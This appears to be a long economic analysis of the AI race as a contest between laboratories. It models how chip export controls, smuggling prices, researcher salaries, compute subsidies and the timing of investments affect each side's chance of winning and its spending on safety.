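Since the budgets are equal and r is 1, this ratio is also the odds that rival 1 wins. At σ = 0.5, the sum in brackets is 0.6 × 3.16 + 0.4, or 2.30. Its square is 5.28, which gives rival 1 an 84 percent chance of winning. Compute contributes 1.90 of the 2.30, so rival 2 spends 83 percent of its budget on chips.

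The table gives rival 2's inputs as multiples of rival 1's, and spending in billions of dollars. The last row assumes that rival 1 keeps its original mix.

| σ | Rival 1's chance | Compute's share of rival 2's budget | Rival 2's compute | Rival 2's researchers | Each rival's total spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.5% | 94% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 11.7 |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 83% | 0.14 | 0.44 | 13.4 |
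| 1 | 79.9% | 60% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 68.5% | 13% | 0.02 | 2.17 | 21.6 |
| Infinity | 50.0% | 0% | 0 | 2.50 | 25.0 |

A laboratory that pays more for chips than its rival uses fewer chips per researcher unless σ is zero, but it shifts spending from chips to salaries only if σ is above one. At σ = 0.5, its researchers are of little use without chips, so it hires fewer than half as many researchers as rival 1 to pay for the chips.

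The price gap hurts rival 2 more when compute has a higher weight. At σ = 1, raising the weight from 0.6 to 0.7 increases the odds against rival 2 from 4:1 to 5:1.

### A higher price or a quota

A quota on how many chips a laboratory may have can leave it with the same compute as a higher chip price would, but with much more money. At σ = 1, rival 2 spends $9.6 billion to get a tenth of rival 1's compute. If a quota allowed it the same chips at rival 1's price, it would pay about $1 billion, hire as many researchers as before and still win 20 percent of the time. On average it would keep $12.7 billion instead of $4.0 billion.

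Complementarity between inputs helps the disadvantaged laboratory under a quota but hurts it under a higher price. In the earlier quota example, the side with a tenth of the compute wins 32 percent of the time at σ = 0.5 and 16 percent at σ = 2. A laboratory that instead pays ten times as much for compute wins 16 percent of the time at σ = 0.5 and 32 percent at σ = 2, because at σ = 0.5 it has to pay for chips it cannot replace with other inputs.

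The difference also matters to a government that wants to help its laboratory. If rival 1 did not react, a subsidy could offset a tenfold price by multiplying rival 2's budget by 5.3 at σ = 0.5, 4.0 at σ = 1 or 2.2 at σ = 2. Under a strict quota, the subsidy could pay only for researchers, and at σ = 0.5 extra researchers cannot close a tenfold gap.

Export controls usually combine a quota with a higher price. A law may set the quota, but smugglers then offer more chips at a higher price, and better enforcement raises that price. A laboratory may be able to buy a few servers at the going rate but find that no dealer can supply tens of thousands.

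### What American and Chinese laboratories pay

In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Parrack estimates a smaller gap in computing power, about 3.5 to 1, between the leading American and Chinese laboratories. The United States hosted around 75 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

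Chip prices alone probably cannot explain a tenfold gap in spending. If the prizes are equal and σ = 1, the side with more expensive chips would spend as much on them as its rival, and it would spend more if σ were lower. A large shortfall therefore suggests that Chinese companies expect less profit from winning, have less capital, or can easily replace compute with researchers.

Revenue figures support the first two explanations. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined. Current revenue is an imperfect guide to the value of winning, partly because a chip shortage limits how many customers a company can serve. But if the expected prizes also differed tenfold, budgets would too, even if all the firms paid the same prices for their inputs.

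Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reports that the newest servers sell there for up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price. This is the black-market price of an additional server, so it overstates the average price a Chinese laboratory pays for compute, which may include rented, older and domestic chips. The average price is a better guide to the laboratory's overall disadvantage, but the price of an additional chip determines how many more it buys.

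Researchers are cheaper in China. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salary is about 2.3 times the middle of that range, and still about twice as high after adjusting for living costs. The adjusted gap matters to a researcher choosing where to work, but a laboratory's costs depend on the unadjusted one.

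The next table combines a fivefold compute price with these salaries. The prizes are equal, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, and r is still 1.

| σ | Chinese side's chance if pay were equal | Its chance if its researchers cost 2.3 times less | Compute's share of its budget in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 24% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 28% | 84% |
| 1 | 28% | 35% | 60% |
| 2 | 34% | 51% | 12% |

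Cheap researchers hardly help if they need expensive chips to be productive. At σ = 2, the cheaper researchers would fully make up for the higher chip prices, but the Chinese laboratory would need about five times as many staff as its rival. The benefit would also be smaller if American laboratories pay more because they attract better researchers. Epoch AI thinks American laboratories probably have the best talent, and notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

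Unequal budgets matter more than either price. At σ = 1, if the American side also spends ten times as much, the Chinese side's chance of winning falls from 35 percent to 5 percent. Removing the chip price gap would raise it only to 12 percent.

### Electricity, and how Chinese laboratories hire

Cheap electricity could do little to offset expensive chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that electricity generally costs less than 10 percent of an American AI data centre's revenue. If electricity made up a tenth of the cost of compute, getting it free would lower that cost by 10 percent and the odds against the laboratory by about 6 percent, whereas a fivefold compute price multiplies those odds by 2.6. Electricity would matter more if China's own chips needed more power for the same work.

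Getting power sooner is worth more than getting it cheaply. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, while a doubling of electricity prices costs it $441 million. The model does not cover China. If data centres there can connect to power faster, and American projects face tighter grid capacity and permitting rules, the time saved could be a bigger advantage than a lower electricity bill.

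Judging by their budgets, the Chinese laboratories Z.ai and MiniMax do not seem to specialise in people, even though their researchers are cheaper. Their compute shares are 72 to 75 percent, against at least 59 percent at Anthropic. If they paid half as much as Anthropic for researchers and the same for chips, Whitfill and Wu's main estimate of σ, 2.58, would imply a Chinese compute share of about 32 percent, starting from Anthropic's 59 percent. Anthropic's own share would have to be close to 90 percent for the prediction to match the actual Chinese shares.

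This is evidence against easy substitution, but it covers only three companies, which define staff costs differently in their accounts. If Chinese researchers cost less because they are less productive, labour is not really cheaper there and the comparison is weak evidence about σ. The companies may also do different kinds of research. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises a study of 1,604 job postings from six major Chinese firms, which found that the firms follow different strategies, as American ones do. The price of chips therefore does not seem to have led them all to work in the same way.

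### Export controls as a one-sided price rise

A price rise that affects only one rival changes both rivals' behaviour. In the model at σ = 1, if the rivals have equal prizes and pay researchers the same, raising rival 2's compute price fivefold lowers each side's spending from $25 billion to $20 billion. Rival 1's research effort falls by 20 percent and rival 2's by 70 percent, so rival 1's chance of winning rises from 50 to 72 percent. A common cap also saves both sides money, but it gives neither side this advantage.

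The United States has repeatedly tightened its chip controls since October 2022, but it loosened some in January 2026. Officials now review exports to China of some chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming that they should refuse (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*). The newer B300 remains banned. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, confirmed that licence requirements also cover Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries (CM Trade Law, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

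Chinese companies could still rent chips in foreign data centres without importing them. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, writes that they dominated the rental market in Southeast Asia. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each). Centres that already provided that much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

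Garcia Herrero considers the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. It applies to a single centre or several linked ones, so a company might still rent small amounts from separate sites. That would be enough for many experiments but not for a large training run. The rule may therefore work more like a higher price for small experiments and a quota for large runs.

Renting was probably far cheaper than smuggling. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) cites a price index from the startup Liquid Compute, which put the rent of a B300 at $7.19 an hour in late November. At that rate, renting a server of eight chips around the clock would cost about $504,000 a year. A smuggled server at $3 million costs about as much as six years' rent, before electricity. If a Chinese laboratory could rent abroad at close to that rate before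 November and has only smuggled servers now, the rule has made its next chip several times more expensive.

### Early effects of the rule

方 (2026) reports in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* that B300 rents inside China have risen by nearly 10 percent since mid-November, while American rents fell by about 7 percent from their October level. Together, these changes would raise the Chinese price relative to the American one by about 18 percent. The rule did not cause all of this change, because the index was already falling in October.

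The rule is also moving chips to other buyers. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers are offering thousands of B300s, which two people familiar with the deals say were meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Asian data centres are offering their spare capacity to American customers, so the rule may lower compute prices for American customers as well as raise them for Chinese companies. In the model, when σ = 1, halving rival 1's compute price has the same effect on the odds as doubling rival 2's.

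The clearest estimate of the effect on research concerns Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer that usually releases a major model every six months. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the company expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If the pace of releases is proportional to composite effort and staff stays the same, doubling the interval implies that Moonshot would lose half its compute at σ = 0, 69 percent at σ = 1 and 74 percent at σ = 2. Any of these losses is plausible, so the forecast provides little evidence about σ. It also assumes a complete cutoff, which has not happened.

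Z.ai's next flagship model is already late, partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation. The new restrictions could delay it further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Chinese developers did have some warning. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) described them trying to rent overseas capacity days before the government announced the rule. Any contracts they signed could reduce the rule's effect until the 90 days run out.

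### What smuggling changes

Smuggled chips set an upper limit on the price of compute in China only if dealers can supply enough of them. Ferreira describes B300 servers as openly for sale, but the resellers in 方's report say they have run out of B300s and that buyers have to take H200s, H100s or A100s instead. Both accounts may be right, since a dealer could find a few B300 servers but not enough to fill a large order.

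Liu reports in *Nvidia’s Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300s on systems linked to China Telecom's network. This confirms that banned chips reach China but indicates little about how many do, since 32 chips would fill only four servers.

Enforcement also affects the price of older chips. In June 2026, after a crackdown on smuggling, the price of servers with A100 chips tripled to as much as $82,000 (James, 2026, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). Buyers also adapted graphics cards made for video games. This suggests that different chips are fairly good substitutes, so a shortage of the newest ones spreads across the whole market.

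### Does the gap widen or narrow?

One view is that the controls will leave Chinese developers further behind. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the US government and American companies are closing off methods these developers have long relied on. This view depends on the assumptions that researchers cannot easily replace compute (σ is at or below one) and that the race will be decided before China can produce enough good chips of its own. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, but is less certain about the years after that.

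The opposing view is that expensive chips push Chinese companies towards efficient algorithms and domestic hardware. DeepSeek developed several methods that save compute. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took perhaps a tenth of the compute used for OpenAI's first reasoning model, although the figure for OpenAI's model is a guess. Z.ai says a new design lets its more recent GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, match models three to four times as large.

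This second view combines two responses that work best at different values of σ. Replacing chips with researchers works well only if σ is above one. But making each chip do more helps most if σ is below one, because compute then takes up most of the restricted laboratory's budget. In the tenfold price example, suppose rival 2 finds a method that doubles what a chip can do, and keeps it secret. Its chance of winning rises from 16 to 25 percent at σ = 0.5, but only from 32 to 34 percent at σ = 2. If rival 1 adopts the method too, rival 2's chance is 18 percent at σ = 0.5. At σ = 2 it is 25 percent, which is lower than if nobody had found the method.

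But a strong incentive to save compute does not guarantee success, because testing new algorithms takes compute and some of the best methods save more of it in larger runs. Epoch AI points out that laboratories with a lot of compute produced many of the most notable innovations, including scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer. It doubts that laboratories with a tenth of the compute can find new methods much faster than their rivals.

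Domestic chips could close the price gap more directly, because no laboratory would pay more for a smuggled chip than for domestic chips that do the same work. At σ = 1, with equal pay and prizes, the restricted side has a 28 percent chance of winning when its compute price is five times its rival's. If domestic chips lower that price to three times the rival's, its chance rises to 34 percent, and at one and a half times it rises to 44 percent. 方 cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to shift their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic suppliers. The shift suggests that domestic chips are becoming usable, though it may only mean that the companies have no better option.

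The new rule could slow this shift too. According to Garcia Herrero, foreign chipmakers such as TSMC and Samsung now need a licence to make chips designed in China. Chinese designers would then depend more on Chinese factories, and Epoch AI expects that quickly expanding production there will be hard. American policy could also reduce demand for Chinese chips. 方 reports that President Trump has suggested allowing sales to China of Blackwell chips, which include the B300, in two to three years, once a newer generation is available.

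More time could help the restricted side, because factories can expand and σ may rise as researchers develop methods that suit their equipment. But if AI came to do all the research, a laboratory that paid five times as much for compute would have only a 17 percent chance of winning at any σ. Over the next two or three years, the controls will more likely widen the gap than narrow it. After that, the outcome depends on whether China's chips improve before AI can do most of the research.

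## Compute prices and spending on safety

Expensive chips slow a laboratory's capability research, but they also raise the cost of its safety work. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a contest model to find out which effect is stronger. In the model, a disaster can destroy the prize for everybody, so a price change can matter a great deal even if it doesn't change the odds of winning.

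### Performance and safety from the same chips

Each player buys compute at a price c per unit. It uses an amount Xp to improve performance and an amount Xs to improve safety:

p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ).

Here p is performance, and B and A measure how productive the player is at producing performance and safety, respectively. One percent more compute for performance raises performance by β percent, and one percent more for safety raises safety by α percent. θ describes how much harder safety becomes as systems improve. At θ = 1, one percent more performance lowers safety by one percent unless the player adds safety compute. A negative θ would mean better systems are easier to make safe.

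A player's safety, s, is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so a player with s = 9 has a 90 percent chance of not causing one. In the main version of the model, either player can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins, and the chance S that neither does is the product of the two players' values of s/(1 + s). In a second version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

A player's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. This is Tullock's rule with a decisiveness of 1 for performance, and therefore of β for the compute that goes into it. The winner gets a prize of 1. After a disaster nobody gets the prize and each player loses d. In the main version, a player's average payoff is

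S·q − (1 − S)·d − c·(Xp + Xs).

Each player's spending on safety also benefits the other, so both spend too little. Jensen gives an example in *Safety and performance with competing managers*. A risky step triples a player's payoff but adds a 50% chance that everyone gets nothing. If both players are careful, each gets 1. If only one takes the step, that player gets 1.5 on average and the other gets 0.5. Each does better by taking the step whatever the other does, so both take it and get 0.75 on average.

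### When expensive compute makes AI safer

When the players are identical, a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ is greater than α/β. The paper's introduction states this condition the other way round, but the algebra supports this version.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

s = (A/B^θ)·Xs^α·Xp^(−θβ).

If a player multiplies its compute for both safety and performance by λ, its safety changes by a factor of λ^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5. When θ is 1.5, halving both uses of compute raises the odds of avoiding a disaster by 19 percent, because the drop in performance improves safety more than the cut in safety compute reduces it. When θ is 0.5, halving both lowers those odds by 16 percent.

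Does a higher price really reduce both uses in the same proportion? With two identical players, the conditions for the best budget are

c·Xs = α·S·(½ + d)/(1 + s)

c·Xp = β·S·[¼ − θ·(½ + d)/(1 + s)].

The price does not appear on the right-hand side of either equation, so at any given level of safety each player spends a fixed sum on each use. Doubling the price therefore halves the quantity bought for each use. The players then adjust how they divide their money, which for α up to 0.5 and θ of zero or more can reduce the change in safety but cannot reverse it.

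The table shows the chance of a disaster in an example with α = β = 0.5 and d = 1, so each player loses as much in a disaster as the prize is worth. A is set separately in each row so that all rows have the same risk at the original price.

| θ | Original price | Price doubles | Price rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 18.4% | 23.1% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 1.5 | 16.7% | 16.0% | 14.3% |

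Even a tenfold price rise changes the risk only moderately here, and the direction depends on θ, which nobody has measured. AEI's *AI has been a race to the bottom towards alignment* reports that misalignment scores fell sharply in 2025 while models became more capable. This could mean that θ is negative, in which case expensive compute would always lower safety. But the scores could also have fallen because developers put more effort into safety, and then the sign of θ would remain unknown. AEI warns that the trend may not continue with much stronger models.

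### A subsidy to one laboratory

If d is above zero, a subsidy large enough to leave the other player far behind can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely. The leader has little need to worry about losing, so it can use its cheap compute for safety. The laggard has little reason to pursue performance, and a weak system is easy to keep safe. If either player can cause a disaster, the result also requires θ to be above zero, a condition that Jensen and colleagues do not state. At θ = 0, the laggard's weak performance does not make its system safer, and some risk remains however large the subsidy.

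The next table shows how large the subsidy would have to be, using the example's middle row, where θ = 1 and A/B = 10. Changing both prices by the same proportion has no effect in this case, so only their ratio matters.

| Laggard's price relative to the leader's | Leader's chance of winning if there is no disaster | Chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 50% | 16.7% |
| 2 times | 58% | 16.5% |
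| 5 times | 68% | 15.7% |
| 10 times | 74% | 14.8% |
| 50 times | 85% | 11.9% |

A fivefold gap lowers the risk by only one percentage point. A small subsidy can also do harm. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, warns that safety may be especially poor when one side has a slight lead, because the other may give up safety to catch up. In the example, a twofold gap raises the laggard's own chance of causing a disaster from 8.7 to 8.8 percent, though the leader's improvement more than offsets this. When θ is higher, cheaper compute also makes the subsidised player less safe, for the same reason as in the symmetric case.

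### Choosing which laboratory to help

If the available subsidy is modest, it matters who receives it. Jensen and colleagues compare two players, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same compute. They halve the compute price for one or both.

When safety gets much harder as performance grows (high θ), subsidizing the more productive player is better than subsidizing its rival. It widens the gap and takes some competitive pressure off the leader, whereas subsidizing the weaker player would bring the two closer together and tempt both to neglect safety. At the highest values of θ plotted, no subsidy is best. When θ is low, both players are willing to pay for safety, and the main danger is that a player who is behind will neglect it. If either player can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidize the less productive one. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidizing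 the more productive player is better whenever θ is above −1.

The model supports subsidising the more careful laboratory only in some cases. Suppose one player correctly believes that A is 10 and the other believes it is higher, so the second player thinks safety is cheaper than it is. If only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the first player is safer when the second player's error is large enough. When the error is smaller, subsidising the second player may be safer. This rule does not hold if either player can cause a disaster.

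Players can also face the same cost of safety but differ in how much they would lose from a disaster. In *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, Jensen finds that it is often better to charge the more careful player the higher price, because that player gives up little safety when it falls behind, whereas a careless player would take more risks. In some cases this holds even if the careful player is also better at producing safety. Jensen is not certain what drives the result but suspects that it depends on the assumption that a player can cause a disaster without winning. If a careless player instead gave up when it fell behind, the main argument against helping its careful rival would no longer apply.

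These comparisons are weaker evidence than the result for identical players. Jensen and colleagues find equilibria by computer, letting each player respond to the other's last choice until neither player changes its choice. They accept a claim if it holds at every combination of parameters they test, so an exception could lie between the combinations they tested.

### Safety researchers as a second input

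Jensen and colleagues leave researchers out of the model partly for simplicity and partly because a laboratory can add chips more easily than staff when prices change. They leave other inputs to future work. Safety and capabilities research may need very different amounts of compute. In a comment on *Why would AI companies use human level AI to do alignment*, Josh You writes that much current safety research doesn't seem very compute-intensive, and that he knows of no safety experiments close to the scale of training a frontier model.

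Researchers can be added by splitting each exponent in two. Suppose performance has an exponent of 0.3 on compute and 0.2 on researchers, matching the earlier weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and safety has 0.1 on compute and 0.4 on researchers. Both totals are still 0.5. If compute becomes more expensive while salaries stay the same, the players cut compute in both uses and at first keep the same researchers. Only the compute exponents then matter, so safety rises if θ is above 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33, instead of 1. If researchers become more expensive instead, safety rises only if θ is above 0.4/0.2, or 2.

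For any θ between 0.33 and 2, then, higher chip prices make AI safer, while higher researcher salaries make it less safe. If safety work depends mainly on people, the case for raising compute prices is considerably stronger than in the one-input model. However, if compute and researchers are good substitutes in capability research, laboratories would respond to higher chip prices by hiring more researchers, which could raise salaries and make some safety researchers too expensive to hire.

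Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. There may be so few because suitable people are scarce or because laboratories choose not to hire them. More money would mostly raise their pay only if suitable people are scarce.

AI could eventually do the safety work too, which would raise the compute exponent for safety. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper, disputes the assumption that more capable AI will automatically make alignment research more productive. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that automation will make most areas of capability research ten times faster before it does the same for most areas of safety research. If so, capability research will depend more heavily on compute for a time, and the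 value of θ above which expensive compute improves safety will fall further.

Later race models treat safety differently, but the closest ones still don't include safety staff with their own wage. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), safety advances at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, and danger grows as the leading firm's technology gets further ahead of it. Firms can't buy safety, so they can reduce the danger only by slowing down. Gan takes a middle position, assuming that half of normal safety progress needs no dedicated compute. Quadrupling safety's share of compute makes safety progress only 1.5 times as fast. In a companion paper, Gan finds that the more safety progress happens without dedicated compute, the better it is to take extra safety compute from capability research instead of from serving customers, because slower capability research gives that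 progress more time.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms divide a given amount of resources between speed and safety. More resources per firm always bring artificial general intelligence sooner, but their effect on risk depends on the number of firms. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the number of identical players does not affect whether a higher compute price helps, so the two models could lead to opposite recommendations about the same chip tax.

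### When a laboratory can quit

Jensen and colleagues do not let players enter or leave the race, and they acknowledge that the model may therefore describe extreme cases poorly. A subsidy to one player works best in those extreme cases. In the example with θ = 1, the laggard would do better to stop spending once its compute costs about 86 times as much as the leader's. The chance of a disaster is still about 11 percent at that point. To predict the effect of a larger subsidy, the model would have to include how the leader behaves without a rival and whether a new one might appear.

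A price rise for all laboratories could also be more effective if one quits the race as a result. Gan's calibrated model assumes a pessimistic 75 percent chance of catastrophe with three racing laboratories, and the chance falls to 53 percent with two. If expensive chips drove out the third laboratory, its exit could matter more than how the remaining two divide their compute.

When the prize is fixed, a subsidised leader relaxes because more performance would barely raise its chance of winning. But if better AI is worth more in itself, the leader has a reason to keep pushing, and Jensen and colleagues accept that even a very large subsidy might then not remove the risk. For identical players, however, a prize that grows with performance strengthens the case for a high compute price whenever d is above zero. The higher price lowers performance and shrinks the prize, so avoiding a disaster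 becomes more important relative to winning.

### Subsidies with conditions

Jensen concludes in his summary that changing compute prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation* describes his follow-up work with Trager and Emery-Xu, in which three alternatives generally do better than a subsidy that laboratories can spend as they like. A funder can subsidise only safety research, subsidise any laboratory that an auditor certifies as safe enough, or penalise laboratories that fail the audit. The two audit-based policies can achieve more safety at a lower cost than the subsidy for safety research.

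A likely reason is that laboratories can respond to cheaper safety by racing harder. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to put 25 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5 percent raises the share going to capability research from 50 to 75 percent. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75 to about 54 percent, but faster research cancels part of the benefit. An audit that sets a minimum level of safety makes this response harder, because a laboratory that speeds up must add enough safety work to keep its certificate. The auditor must judge how safe the laboratory will be after it receives the subsidy, since a laboratory that was careful before might use the money to race.

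## Inputs committed early and inputs added late

A laboratory has to arrange its data centres well before it hires the last of the researchers who will use them. The contest models so far leave out this order because both rivals choose every input at once. *Dynamic Multi‐Activity Contests* (Arbatskaya and Mialon, 2012) divides the contest into two stages. Both players choose their long-run efforts, see each other's choices, and then choose their short-run efforts. The paper's main result is that total spending is always lower than when the players choose everything simultaneously.

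### Solving the contest backwards

Let compute be the long-run input, with weight a, and researchers the short-run input, with weight b. By the time the rivals hire, their compute is fixed, and any difference in it is a fixed advantage for one side. The budget rule from the one-stage contest then applies to hiring alone, so each rival spends

r·b·p1·p2·v

on researchers. The product p1·p2 is largest when the odds are even. With r = 1 and the usual prize and weights, equal rivals still spend $10 billion each. If rival 1 has twice the compute, each spends $9.6 billion, and if it has ten times the compute, each spends $6.4 billion. Rival 2 hires less because more researchers would hardly improve its poor chance, and rival 1 hires less because it will probably win anyway.

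Both rivals foresee this when they buy compute. If rival 1 is the favourite, more compute makes the contest more lopsided and leads rival 2 to hire fewer researchers, which is an extra gain for rival 1. More compute for rival 2 makes the contest closer and leads rival 1 to hire more, which cancels part of rival 2's gain. Their spending on compute is therefore

rival 1: r·a·p1·p2·v·[1 + r·b·(p1 − p2)]

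rival 2: r·a·p1·p2·v·[1 − r·b·(p1 − p2)].

The terms in square brackets are absent when the rivals choose everything at once. They cancel when the two budgets are added, so the formula for total spending is 2r·p1·p2·v in both versions. Total spending is lower with two stages only because the favourite buys more compute and its rival less, which moves the odds further from even and so reduces p1·p2.

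In the next table, rival 2 pays more for compute, and both pay the same for researchers. Each cell gives the result when the rivals choose everything at once, followed by the result with two stages. Dollar amounts are in billions.

| Rival 2's compute price | Total spending | Rival 1's chance | Rival 1 keeps on average | Rival 2 keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 50.0, 50.0 | 50%, 50% | 25.0, 25.0 | 25.0, 25.0 |
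| 2 times | 47.9, 46.5 | 60%, 63% | 36.3, 38.5 | 15.8, 15.0 |
| 5 times | 39.9, 34.9 | 72%, 77% | 52.5, 57.7 | 7.6, 7.4 |
| 10 times | 32.1, 25.7 | 80%, 85% | 63.9, 69.9 | 4.0, 4.4 |

The top row shows that "always lower" holds only when the rivals are unequal. When they are equal, a slightly larger data centre leaves p1·p2 almost unchanged, so neither can influence the other's hiring by building a little more. The saving is small for a twofold price gap and reaches 20 percent for a tenfold gap, where even rival 2 is better off because it saves more on compute and salaries than it loses in expected prize.

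The saving also depends on how much of the research effort the rivals commit early. It is greatest when the early and late inputs have about equal weight, and disappears if one has almost all the weight.

### When the result fails

The result assumes that both rivals act simultaneously within each stage. In *Optimal sequential contests*, Hinnosaar (2024) studies contestants who each choose effort once, some after seeing earlier choices, and finds that this information raises total effort. For example, three identical laboratories at r = 1 spend a total of 67 percent of the prize if they choose simultaneously and 79 percent if they choose one after another.

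When the two laboratories are unequal, the effect depends on which one commits first. The next table uses the earlier twofold price gap, but one laboratory commits its whole budget before the other chooses.

| Who commits first | Total spending | Rival 1 keeps on average | Rival 2 keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 47.9 | 36.3 | 15.8 |
| Rival 1, the favourite | 56.2 | 37.9 | 5.9 |
| Rival 2 | 38.6 | 44.9 | 16.5 |

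When the favourite goes first, rival 2 cuts its spending from $23.9 billion to $18.4 billion, but the favourite's spending rises by much more. An early build-out can therefore discourage a rival and still make the race more expensive. Both sides do best if the weaker one goes first. Morgan and Várdy (2005) report in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* that earlier work on contests found that players who can choose when to move settle on this order.

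Another assumption is that the composite is Cobb-Douglas, which means the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, σ, is 1. Suppose two equal rivals each have $15 billion of compute, and rival 1 doubles its compute before either hires researchers. At σ = 0.5, rival 1 hires 23 percent more researchers than it would have and rival 2 hires 4 percent fewer, so their combined spending on researchers rises. At σ = 2, rival 1 hires about a third fewer and rival 2 hires 4 percent fewer. A large data centre can therefore commit its owner to more hiring later if compute and researchers are complements.

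In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) find no robust theoretical foundation for the general idea that uneven contests reduce effort, at least in single-stage contests. They also find that in one class of widely used models, inequality can either raise or lower total effort. Once compute is fixed, the hiring stage here is a single-stage contest, so the discouragement in the first table depends a good deal on Tullock's formula.

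### Which AI inputs come first

The two-stage model fits best when the inputs that take longest to obtain are also the ones rivals can see. This is roughly true of AI, with one large exception.

| Input | How soon a laboratory can add more | What rivals can see |
|---|---|---|
| New data centres | slowly, after securing land, power and chips | the building, but not what its chips are doing |
| Long-term compute contracts | as the supplier's sites open | often the total value, rarely the terms |
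| Research staff | in months, faster for a few people than for a large team | approximate numbers, but not what they work on |
| Purchased data | quickly if it exists, slowly if someone has to make it | some deals, but not how useful the data is |
| Algorithmic ideas | unpredictably | little until a release, a paper or a leak |

Algorithms are the exception because a laboratory may build on years of work that its rivals cannot see. Rivals cannot respond to an early input they do not observe. In *Dynamic Multiactivity Contests*, the working-paper version of their study, Arbatskaya and Mialon (2010) treat a contest with hidden early efforts as equivalent to one in which the players choose everything at once. The two-stage model should therefore describe competition in data centres better than competition in algorithms.

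Compute is also less fixed than the model assumes. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's compute drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI therefore added more than two thirds of its end-of-2025 capacity within a year. These figures show how fast the capacity arrived, but not how long before that OpenAI ordered it. Still, a laboratory that tripled its compute each year could close a threefold gap in one year if the leader's compute did not grow. Treating compute as fixed is reasonable for a race that will be over in months. In a race that lasts several years, laboratories can decide each year what to build after seeing the previous year's results.

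### What rivals can see

OpenAI is the only frontier laboratory that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time in terms of power. Epoch AI estimates the others' capacity from financial filings, analysts' reports and its own study of data centres. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. The 90 percent range for DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so an outsider cannot tell whether it or OpenAI had more compute.

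In the model, this uncertainty would hardly change how much the laboratories should spend on researchers. Suppose research compute is proportional to these totals and the two laboratories are otherwise equal. OpenAI's chance against DeepMind is then 58 percent at the bottom of DeepMind's range and 44 percent at the top, but each side's best spending on researchers only moves from $9.7 billion to $9.9 billion. When OpenAI faces SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five, each side's best spending is still $9.1 billion. Compute gaps among the leading American laboratories seem too small to discourage much hiring.

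A false announcement would gain little for the same reason. If a laboratory convinced an equal rival that it had twice its actual compute, the rival would spend $9.6 billion on researchers instead of $10 billion, which would be worth about $0.4 billion to the bluffing laboratory. An exaggerated build-out is more plausibly aimed at investors, customers and suppliers than at reducing a rival's spending on researchers.

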